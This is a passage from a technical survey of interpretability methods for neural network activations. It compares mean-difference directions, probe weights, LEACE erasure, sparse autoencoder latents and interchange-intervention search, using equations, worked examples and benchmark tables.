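Haufe and colleagues' conversion works here too. The total covariance has 2.25 in the top left corner instead of 1.25, and multiplying it by (3.25, −1.73) gives (4.31, 0), which lies along $u$. But applying the conversion to $u$ itself, as if it were the probe's weights, gives (2.25, 1.73), which is 38 degrees from the concept. The result includes the nuisance feature because the score $u \cdot x$ contains a lot of it. A mean-difference direction therefore needs no conversion before it is added to activations, and converting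 it makes it worse.

Changing the coordinates doesn't affect this advantage. The mean difference changes in the same way as the activations, so adding it is the same edit in every coordinate system, which is generally not true of adding the probe's weights.

### Planted concepts in image networks

Nobody knows the true encoding direction in a language model, so estimates are hard to check. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) worked around this by putting chosen concepts into images. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. The other parts were random, so a network could only classify the birds by the defining part.

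They trained three kinds of image network on each dataset. They then showed a network two versions of an image, with and without the concept, and subtracted the activations to get the true displacement for that image. They compared these displacements with the mean difference and with the weights of several linear classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines.

In VGG16, one of the three networks, the mean difference had a higher average cosine similarity with the true displacements than the support vector machine's weights did. This held in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without it, as theory predicts. The other classifiers and networks showed the same trends. Rescaling the activations first brought the classifiers' weights closer to the true displacements,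 but the mean difference remained closer.

This comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because it treats an average displacement as the truth, and the mean difference estimates that displacement. Pahde and colleagues' tests of practical uses depend less on this assumption. One uses TCAV, a standard way to measure whether an image network's output depends on a concept. TCAV takes the dot product of the concept's vector and the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The TCAV score is the share of concept-containing images for which this product is positive. A score near 0.5 indicates that the concept has little influence.

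The three bird classifiers have to rely on the defining parts, so their scores should be far from 0.5. For two of them, the mean difference gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while probe weights understated the dependence. For the third, ResNet18, every method gave a perfect score. Probe weights can also overstate dependence. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional model whose output ignored the concept. The mean difference correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but the sensitivity measured with a support vector machine's weights changed with the direction of an irrelevant source of variation.

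They also tried to stop the networks from relying on the planted marks. They fine-tuned each network with an extra penalty on its sensitivity to the estimated direction, then tested it on images that all carried the mark. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

| Network and planted mark | No correction | Logistic direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
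| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The mean difference did better in five of the six cases, sometimes by a lot. The exception was ResNet18 on brightened X-rays, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the planted one. In ResNet18 with timestamps, however, correcting the model with the mean difference lowered accuracy on unmarked images from 0.84 to 0.76, while the logistic direction lowered it only to 0.83.

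### Erasing a concept

*LEACE* proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the class means differ. This holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. An eraser therefore has to remove the difference between the means.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. When the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If the class means are equal, any linear probe gives both classes the same average score, so assigning that score to every example does at least as well as the probe.

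For the other half, start from the best constant guess, which predicts the proportion $\pi$ of positives for every example. The gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - y)\,x\big] = -\pi(1-\pi)\,d$$

If the means differ, this isn't zero, so small weights along $d$ lower the loss and the probe beats the constant guess.

However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. For example, suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. Logistic regression would not find this score, because the few large mistakes would increase its loss too much.

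In the worked example, projecting out the Fisher direction instead of the mean difference leaves the class means 0.94 apart, and a new probe still gets an AUROC of 0.63. Much more information about the class can survive in a real model. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* describes a test on Llama-2-7b-chat, using pairs of short scenarios labelled by which one is more pleasant. Logistic regression gave the best classifier, with an accuracy of about 83%. But after the researchers projected out its weight vector, a new classifier did as well as if they had removed nothing. Projecting out the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE.

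An older method repeatedly trains probes and removes their weight vectors. The LEACE paper compares it with LEACE on BERT, an early language model, by erasing the part of speech of each word. After 20 rounds the older method had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions for the 18 categories. The methods also gave different results for where BERT uses this information. Erasure damaged its predictions most at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE. Since the older method removes hundreds of dimensions, much of its damage may be unrelated to parts of speech.

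The least disruptive eraser needs both kinds of direction. For a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot d}\; d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations. The Fisher direction determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction is along the mean difference. In the worked example, this changes activations by an average squared distance of 1.33. Simply projecting out the mean difference changes them by 2.25, because it also removes the part of the nuisance feature that lies along $u$.

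Accounting for covariance also matters in practice. When LEACE erased part of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. With an eraser that ignored the correlations between coordinates, it rose to 3.24.

An even smaller edit is possible if the label of every activation is known. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, shows that with balanced classes, the smallest edit that equalises the means adds $d/2$ to every negative activation and subtracts $d/2$ from every positive one. The group warns that this can make the concept *easier* for a nonlinear network to detect, because the edit depends on the label.

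### Editing without knowing the readout

Someone who wants to change how a model treats a concept usually doesn't know the weights that later layers use to read out that concept. If they did, they could change the readout most, for an edit of a given size, by adding a vector parallel to those weights. EleutherAI asks which vector is safest to add when the weights are unknown.

If the model's readout is linear, with weights $\beta$, and predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, then $\beta \cdot d > 0$, where $d$ is the difference between class means. Otherwise the readout's average score would be no higher for positives than for negatives, and by Jensen's inequality it could not beat a constant. No other assumption is needed, so the labels may contain errors and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the researcher's. Owen and Roediger proved a similar result for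 fitted logistic regression, while this one covers every linear predictor that beats a constant.

Adding $d$ therefore always moves the reading the right way. For any other direction, some readout that meets the assumption would move the wrong way. In the worked example, a readout with weights (1, 3) includes a lot of the nuisance feature but still predicts the concept, with an AUROC of 0.59. A step of length 1 along the mean difference raises its reading by 1, while one along the Fisher direction lowers it by 0.53.

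Editing along the mean difference is worst-case optimal in this sense. The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size. If $\beta$ is almost perpendicular to $d$, the edit will have almost no effect.

### The assumption about nuisance features

The theorems about erasing and editing hold whatever else differs between the classes. But the mean difference includes every average difference between the classes, so it is the direction that encodes the concept only if nuisance features have the same average in both.

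Researchers can design datasets to make the assumption plausible. For each city, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", so every city appeared equally often in both classes. They also drew the countries for the false statements with the same frequencies as in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than average, and the mean difference would have included a direction for China.

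Even in a balanced dataset, averages differ by chance. In the worked example, sampling error typically turns the estimated direction by about 7 degrees with 100 examples per class and by about 2 degrees with 1,000. Errors in thousands of coordinates can add up to a larger angle. The test on Llama-2-7b-chat shows the effect of such errors. After erasure, a new classifier was at chance when trained on the examples used to estimate the direction, but did better than chance when trained on fresh examples.

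More data doesn't correct the error from a confound, another feature whose true average differs between the classes. If the nuisance feature in the worked example averaged 1 higher among positives (half its standard deviation), the mean difference would point 19 degrees away from the concept, however many examples there were. Haufe and colleagues note that data analysis alone can't determine whether two correlated signals belong together in the brain or the experiment happened to trigger both.

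## The case for sparse autoencoder features

A confound enters the mean difference through the labels. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions from ordinary text before anyone has chosen a concept to look for, so flaws in a labelled dataset can't distort those directions. Researchers still need labels later to match directions to concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text, records the activation at one layer for every token, and trains a separate network with a single hidden layer to rebuild each activation. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the equations for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

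Each latent $j$ has an encoder vector $e_j$. The encoder takes its dot product with the activation $x$ and adds an offset $c_j$. A sparsity rule then sets the result to zero unless it reaches the latent's threshold $\theta_j$:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} e_j \cdot x + c_j & \text{if } e_j \cdot x + c_j \ge \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some other designs keep only the $k$ largest values instead. The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder vector $f_j$ by its value and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $b$:

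$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j f_j$$

Training adjusts the vectors, offsets and thresholds to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_0$$

averaged over the recorded activations. The first part is the reconstruction loss. In the second, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $\beta$ sets the cost of each one. Jørgensen and Hansen used autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, of which only 10 or 11 are active on an average token.

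Without the sparsity term, any vectors that span the space could reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the loss wouldn't favour the feature directions. Suppose a model has two features with encoding directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), at 60 degrees to each other, and texts rarely contain both. Most activations then lie along one of two lines. A dictionary of those two vectors describes most activations with one active latent, while any other pair needs two active latents for at least one of the lines. The true directions therefore give the lowest loss, even though they aren't perpendicular and training uses no labels. This argument weakens if the features often occur together.

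A latent's encoder and decoder vectors generally point in different directions. An encoder vector that reads the feature along (1, 0) without interference from the other feature must be proportional to (1, −0.58), which is 30 degrees away. The Fisher direction in the earlier example tilted away from the nuisance feature by almost the same angle, for the same reason. The threshold allows a smaller tilt in the encoder vector. For example, if only the other feature is present, at strength 1, the vector (1, 0) gives a reading of 0.5, which a threshold of 0.6 would set to zero. Because the encoder and decoder directions generally differ, Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vector as the feature, citing Haufe and colleagues' argument about filters and patterns.

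### Splitting a mixed direction into parts

If the true statements in a dataset are also more formal than the false ones, the mean difference combines truth with formality. In ordinary text, the two often occur separately, so training a sparse autoencoder on such text favors giving each its own latent.

The decoder equation then shows what the mean difference is made of. Averaging it over each class and subtracting gives

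$$d = \sum_j \big(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}\big)\, f_j \;+\; \big(\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are latent $j$'s average values in the two classes and $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ is the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The equation holds exactly, however good or bad the autoencoder is. It has the same form as the earlier formula for the mean difference, but with learned vectors in place of unknown ones. An analyst can go through the latents with the largest terms, find the one for formality and leave it out. Neither the mean difference nor a probe's weight vector comes with such a list.

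In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe preliminary work at Anthropic in which they trained logistic regression on latents, using synthetic prompts, to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. One latent had a large negative weight, so it counted as evidence of harmlessness, but it responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headers. It was active on 10–15% of the synthetic prompts, and most of its activity was on harmless ones, so the classifier had learned a correlation in the training data that had nothing to do with harm.

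Their classifier also transferred better to prompts in other languages and encodings than a probe on raw activations did, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. That result covers one subject, and the team had trained the autoencoder on extra biology text.

### Matching a latent to a concept

The latents of a newly trained autoencoder have no names, so a common approach is to have a language model read the passages on which a latent is most active and write a short description. The website Neuronpedia publishes many such descriptions, but they can be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that picks out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

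The alternative is to use labelled examples and choose the latent whose average differs most between the classes, or the one with the highest AUROC. This reintroduces the dataset's confounds. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a latent that separates ChatGPT's writing from human writing and found one with an AUROC of 0.82 that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. For headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent responded to strings of numbers. In both cases the labels led to the wrong latent, although they had not changed its direction.

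An analyst can at least look at what a latent responds to and reject the latent. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary probes allow much the same check. They ran their logistic probe for detecting ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored punctuation highest. They still see an advantage in latents, because a set of them gives an analyst several directions to inspect instead of the single direction a probe gives.

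Sometimes no single latent matches a concept that a probe can detect. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in reconstructing a particle's angle with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the validation tests for that property. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations using few active latents, and representing a concept that matters to the analyst may do little to improve that reconstruction. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) propose using supervised probes as an upper bound when judging how well latents recover a concept.

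### Detection on 113 datasets

If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe that chooses among them should need less data and make fewer mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. They used activations at the last token of each text, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all trained on raw activations.

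With so many methods and datasets, latent probes were bound to win somewhere by luck. The team therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with latent probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores of the two sets of picks. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Including latent probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

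Latents also brought no average improvement under harder conditions, when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. For flipped labels, where the validation data was corrupted too, the team compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression. Similarly, latents did about as well as raw activations in Moustafa and colleagues' probes for lies.

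Latent probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active on the French phrase. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents did better on translated prompts, but they tested only one task. Their method also differed in taking each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried that on 60 datasets, and it raised the share on which latents outperformed the competing probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the competing probes a learned way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

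These results are a strong reason not to use latents for monitoring when an ordinary probe will do. They are weaker evidence about encoding directions, because a probe on raw activations can already learn any linear readout. Latents can only help by narrowing the search, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might narrow it only a little. The "living room" latent raises more doubt about whether latents identify the model's features. If the model represents living rooms in a way that French and English share, this latent captures something narrower.

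### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with supervised directions at detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. A language model wrote the positives, and answers without the concept served as negatives. The test set also contained hard negatives, such as passages that use a related word in a different sense.

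To score steering, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. They chose the multiple separately for each method and concept, using half the instructions, and scored it on the other half. For autoencoders, they used the encoder vector to detect concepts and the decoder vector to steer.

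| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good detectors, but the mean difference was more than twice as good for steering. The theory predicts this result if the probe's weights lean away from the encoding direction.

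The detection score of 0.695 reflects the quality of the descriptions as much as that of the latents. Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of these latents, so a latent with an accurate description should have scored well. They partly blame the descriptions, which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Using the labels to choose a different latent nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering.

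### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, think AxBench steered with the wrong latents. A description based on the texts that activate a latent concerns its encoder vector, while steering uses its decoder vector. They propose an *output score* that tests the decoder vector directly:

1. Multiply the decoder vector by the model's output-word matrix, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
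2. Strongly amplify the latent while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,".
3. Take the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's prediction, and multiply its probability by a factor that shrinks as its rank gets worse.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it a little did nothing useful, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a latent in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model write a readable sentence about a girl's hair, as intended. Latents in the first half of the network usually matched the words that activated them but had output scores near zero, while high output scores appeared mainly in the last third.

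Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their scores with the original ones.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, original AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they selected any latents. Selection raised the score 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They also used a different language model as judge and averaged the three ratings over several answers before taking the harmonic mean, an order that can only raise the result. The filtered rows exclude every concept whose latent failed the test, whereas the mean difference was evaluated on all concepts. In a sample of latents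 from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%.

The choice of score is not settled. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token improved steering on three models. Any score of this kind favours latents that act almost directly on the output. A latent in an early layer could represent a concept well and still score zero, because later layers have to process it before it affects any word.

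Jørgensen and Hansen got good steering mostly from better labels. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and treated each latent as a classifier for each tag. After some filtering, including a minimum output score, they kept the 50 latent-tag pairs that agreed best. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's fine-tuned models, but less well than prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

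In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. The results probably differ partly because AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and ignore the rest. Their tags were probably easier to steer toward too, since prompting also did better on them than on AxBench's concepts. Their result suggests that some latents both detect a topic and make the model write about it, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a latent for a concept chosen in advance.

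### Cleaning a supervised direction

Autoencoders can also be used to remove some parts of a mean difference. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the $k$ latents with the largest class differences, set the others to zero, rebuilt every activation, and added back the reconstruction error. They then used the rebuilt activations to compute the mean difference and train a linear probe.

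They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts for each. They measured success as the increase in the share of answers showing the behaviour, compared with no steering. With the best $k$ for each behaviour, cleaning improved the mean difference on five of the six and the probe on four. But nobody knows the best $k$ in advance, so the table holds $k$ fixed and averages their results over the six behaviours.

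| Direction | Uncleaned | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 2,000 | $k$ = 5,000 | $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Cleaning slightly improved the mean difference at three of the four settings, though with 300 prompts, improvements this small could be chance. Cleaning made the probe worse at every setting.

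As the equation for $d$ in terms of latents shows, this kind of cleaning removes thousands of small terms, many of which are sampling error. It can't remove a confound, because a confounded latent has a large class difference and is therefore kept. A person or model has to inspect the remaining latents to remove the confound.

Dropping more terms, along with the reconstruction error, can help further. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) built steering vectors entirely from the decoder vectors of latents with large class differences. They compared these with the ordinary mean difference and a probe's weights on three tasks: choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing sentiment, and making text less toxic. The table gives success rates in per cent.

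| Model and task | Mean difference | Probe | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, conflicting knowledge | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, conflicting knowledge | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 |

The selected latents beat the mean difference in five of the six cases. Their largest lead, on sentiment in Llama-2-7B, came with a fall in fluency from 4.37 to 3.98, so part of it may come from stronger steering. A newer method does better still. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combines 100 latents in Gemma-2-9B and reports higher scores than prompting on five of seven steering targets, and higher scores than Zhao and colleagues' cleaned vectors on most. Those scores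 are the best over a range of strengths and settings.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a new autoencoder for each mean difference they decomposed. They paired each positive activation with a similar negative one and trained the autoencoder, which had only 16 latents, on the differences within pairs. For answers to medical questions, the components in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B corresponded to cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. A mean difference between unsafe and safe answers included components for declining requests, which worked against the rest of the vector.

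To measure how mixed a direction was, they steered 128 answers with it, had a language model name the concept in each, and calculated how similar the names were. On average, the parts produced more similar names than the whole mean difference in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, similarity rose from 0.176 to 0.455 on the medical data. In the one exception, the mean difference was already almost entirely about cyberattacks. Some of the gain came from discarding unclear parts, since applying the same filter to random pairwise differences also made the names more similar. The labels still determine which differences the small autoencoder receives, so this method can separate a confound from a concept only if the two don't always vary together in the dataset.

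*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trains a linear classifier on latents and maps its weights into activation space through the decoder. This is a mismatch, because the weights are for reading the concept from the latents, while the decoder turns changes in latents into changes in activations. Decoding the difference between the classes' average latents would avoid this problem.

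### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

All of these methods assume that latents are the right units. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes two ways this assumption may be wrong. In *feature splitting*, a feature with one latent in a small autoencoder has two or more in a larger one. The paper detects this by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on. Adding a second latent raised accuracy sharply for words beginning with L but barely changed it for words beginning with N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

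Because of splitting, a concept's direction may be a sum of several decoder vectors, some of which are easy to miss. When Liu, Wang and Zou added latents with decoder vectors similar to those already selected, the success rate in Llama-2-7B rose from 59.7% to 62.7% on sentiment and from 80.8% to 85.3% on toxicity. The gain was about one percentage point or less on the other tasks and in Gemma-2-2B.

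*Feature absorption* is a more awkward fault, because it lowers the sparsity loss. Suppose a specific feature $s$, such as the word "short", never occurs without a general feature $a$, such as "begins with S". If the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the activation for "short" is $a + s$. An autoencoder with decoder vectors $a$ and $s$ needs both latents active to reconstruct it, while one with decoder vectors $a$ and $a + s$ needs only the second, so its loss is lower.

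For this to work, the general latent must not activate on "short". An encoder vector of $a - s$ achieves that, since its dot product is 1 with $a$ and 0 with $a + s$. The general latent's decoder vector is still exactly right, but its encoder vector is 45 degrees off, so the latent fails to activate on some of the words it should. The specific latent's error is in its decoder vector, which now includes "begins with S" as well as "short". The paper finds more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders, so using a larger dictionary does not fix the problem.

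Directions also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the seed. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds. Autoencoders that keep the $k$ largest values varied more across seeds than an older design that penalises the sum of the latents' values. Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are one useful way to break up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of the features a model uses.

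The unstable latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one reappears in another run. Most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable latents, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, the unstable latents covered low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs. If a feature occupies a plane instead of a line, two autoencoders can find the same plane but divide it between different latents, so no single latent gives *the* direction of that feature.

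## The case for finding directions by intervention

Logistic directions, mean differences and autoencoder latents are all computed from recorded activations, so a direction found this way can describe the activations perfectly and still have no effect on the output. Advocates of intervention hold that a direction is part of the model's computation only if changing the activation along it changes the output in the same way as changing the concept in the input would.

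Making a given word more likely doesn't meet this standard, because about half of all vectors do that. The researcher has to state in advance how changing the concept should affect the output, and when the output should stay the same.

### Swapping part of an activation

The basic tool is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the activation at some layer, then runs it on the second prompt with the activation at that layer replaced by the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced activation carries information that the model uses to recall the city.

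A whole activation contains everything the model has computed at that point, so this test says little about any one direction. Patching along a direction swaps a single coordinate. Let $x$ be the activation on the base input, $x'$ the activation on a second input, the source, and $u$ a vector of length 1. The new activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,\big(u^\top (x' - x)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the two activations' coordinates along $u$. After the swap, the coordinate along $u$ comes from the source and everything perpendicular to $u$ comes from the base. Unlike steering, the swap doesn't require choosing a strength, because the source determines the size of the change.

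### Learning the direction from swaps

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned this test into a search method called distributed alignment search. The researcher writes down a small algorithm that might solve the task, with the concept as one of its variables. Swapping that variable's value between two inputs in the algorithm gives the expected output for the same swap in the network. Gradient descent then adjusts $u$ until swaps along it produce the expected outputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. For a concept that needs several dimensions, the method learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps the first few rotated coordinates.

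Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two statements, $p$ and $q$, are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Both units mix $p$ with $q$, because the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. The search for $p$ goes as follows:

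1. Assume that the network stores $p$ and $q$ separately and then combines them.
2. Take a base input with $p$ false and $q$ true, and a source with both true. Giving the base the source's $p$ makes both statements true, so the expected answer is "true".
3. Record the activations, which are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source.
4. Try swapping the first hidden unit. The activation becomes (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network wrongly answers "false".
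5. Try swapping along $u$ = (0.94, 0.34). The activation becomes (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

The four possible inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. The table gives the number of pairs for which each direction produces the expected answer.

| Direction | Correct swaps out of 16 |
|---|---|
| First hidden unit, (1, 0) | 15 |
| Steepest direction for the output, (0.71, 0.71) | 12 |
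| Encoding direction of $p$, (0.94, 0.34) | 16 |

The steepest direction does worst because a swap along it copies the source's entire output, which depends on the source's $q$ as well as its $p$. Swaps can therefore rule out the most effective direction for steering. But even a perfect score doesn't identify a single direction, since every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees gets all 16 pairs right.

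Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the expected output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of these interventions.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In the first layer, learned subspaces for the two equality relations reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while groups of neurons (single coordinates of the activation) reached at most 0.73. A further search failed to split the subspace for the first pair's equality into parts representing each object's identity, so the network seemed to represent the relation itself.

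The same check gave a different result for BERT. A learned subspace scored 1.00 when tested as the representation of whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But a second search divided that subspace into parts for the identities of the two words, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace mostly stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Researchers can therefore mislabel a direction that has a perfect score if they don't test rival algorithms.

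Later versions automate more of the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many rotated coordinates to use for each variable, which the original method left to a manual search, and applies this to the language model Alpaca.

### Separate vectors for reading and writing

The swap formula uses $u$ twice, first to read the difference between the two activations and then to write it into the base. One vector can do both jobs in the $p$-and-$q$ network because the two encoding directions are perpendicular. Other cases need a reading vector $r$ and a writing vector $a$, scaled so that $r \cdot a = 1$:

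$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a\,\big(r^\top(x' - x)\big) = (I - P)\,x + P\,x', \qquad P = a\,r^\top$$

Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, because

$$P^2 = a\,(r^\top a)\,r^\top = a\,r^\top = P$$

A matrix with this property is a projection. It is orthogonal if $a$ and $r$ are parallel, which gives the original formula. Otherwise it is oblique, meaning it moves activations along $a$ by an amount set by their component along $r$.

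In the earlier example, the encoding direction was (1, 0) for truth and (1, 1) for familiar wording, and the readout direction for truth was (1, −1). If the base is a false, unfamiliar statement at (0, 0) and the source is a true, familiar one at (2, 1), swapping only truth should give a true, unfamiliar statement at (1, 0).

| Read with | Write along | New activation | Truth reading | Familiarity reading |
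|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding direction | Encoding direction | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Readout direction | Readout direction | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Readout direction | Encoding direction | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Swapping along the encoding direction alone transfers too much truth, because the source's familiarity is counted as extra truth. Swapping along the readout direction alone transfers the right amount of truth but lowers familiarity. Only the oblique swap transfers the right amount of truth and leaves familiarity unchanged. The LEACE eraser is also an oblique projection, which reads with the Fisher direction and writes along the mean difference.

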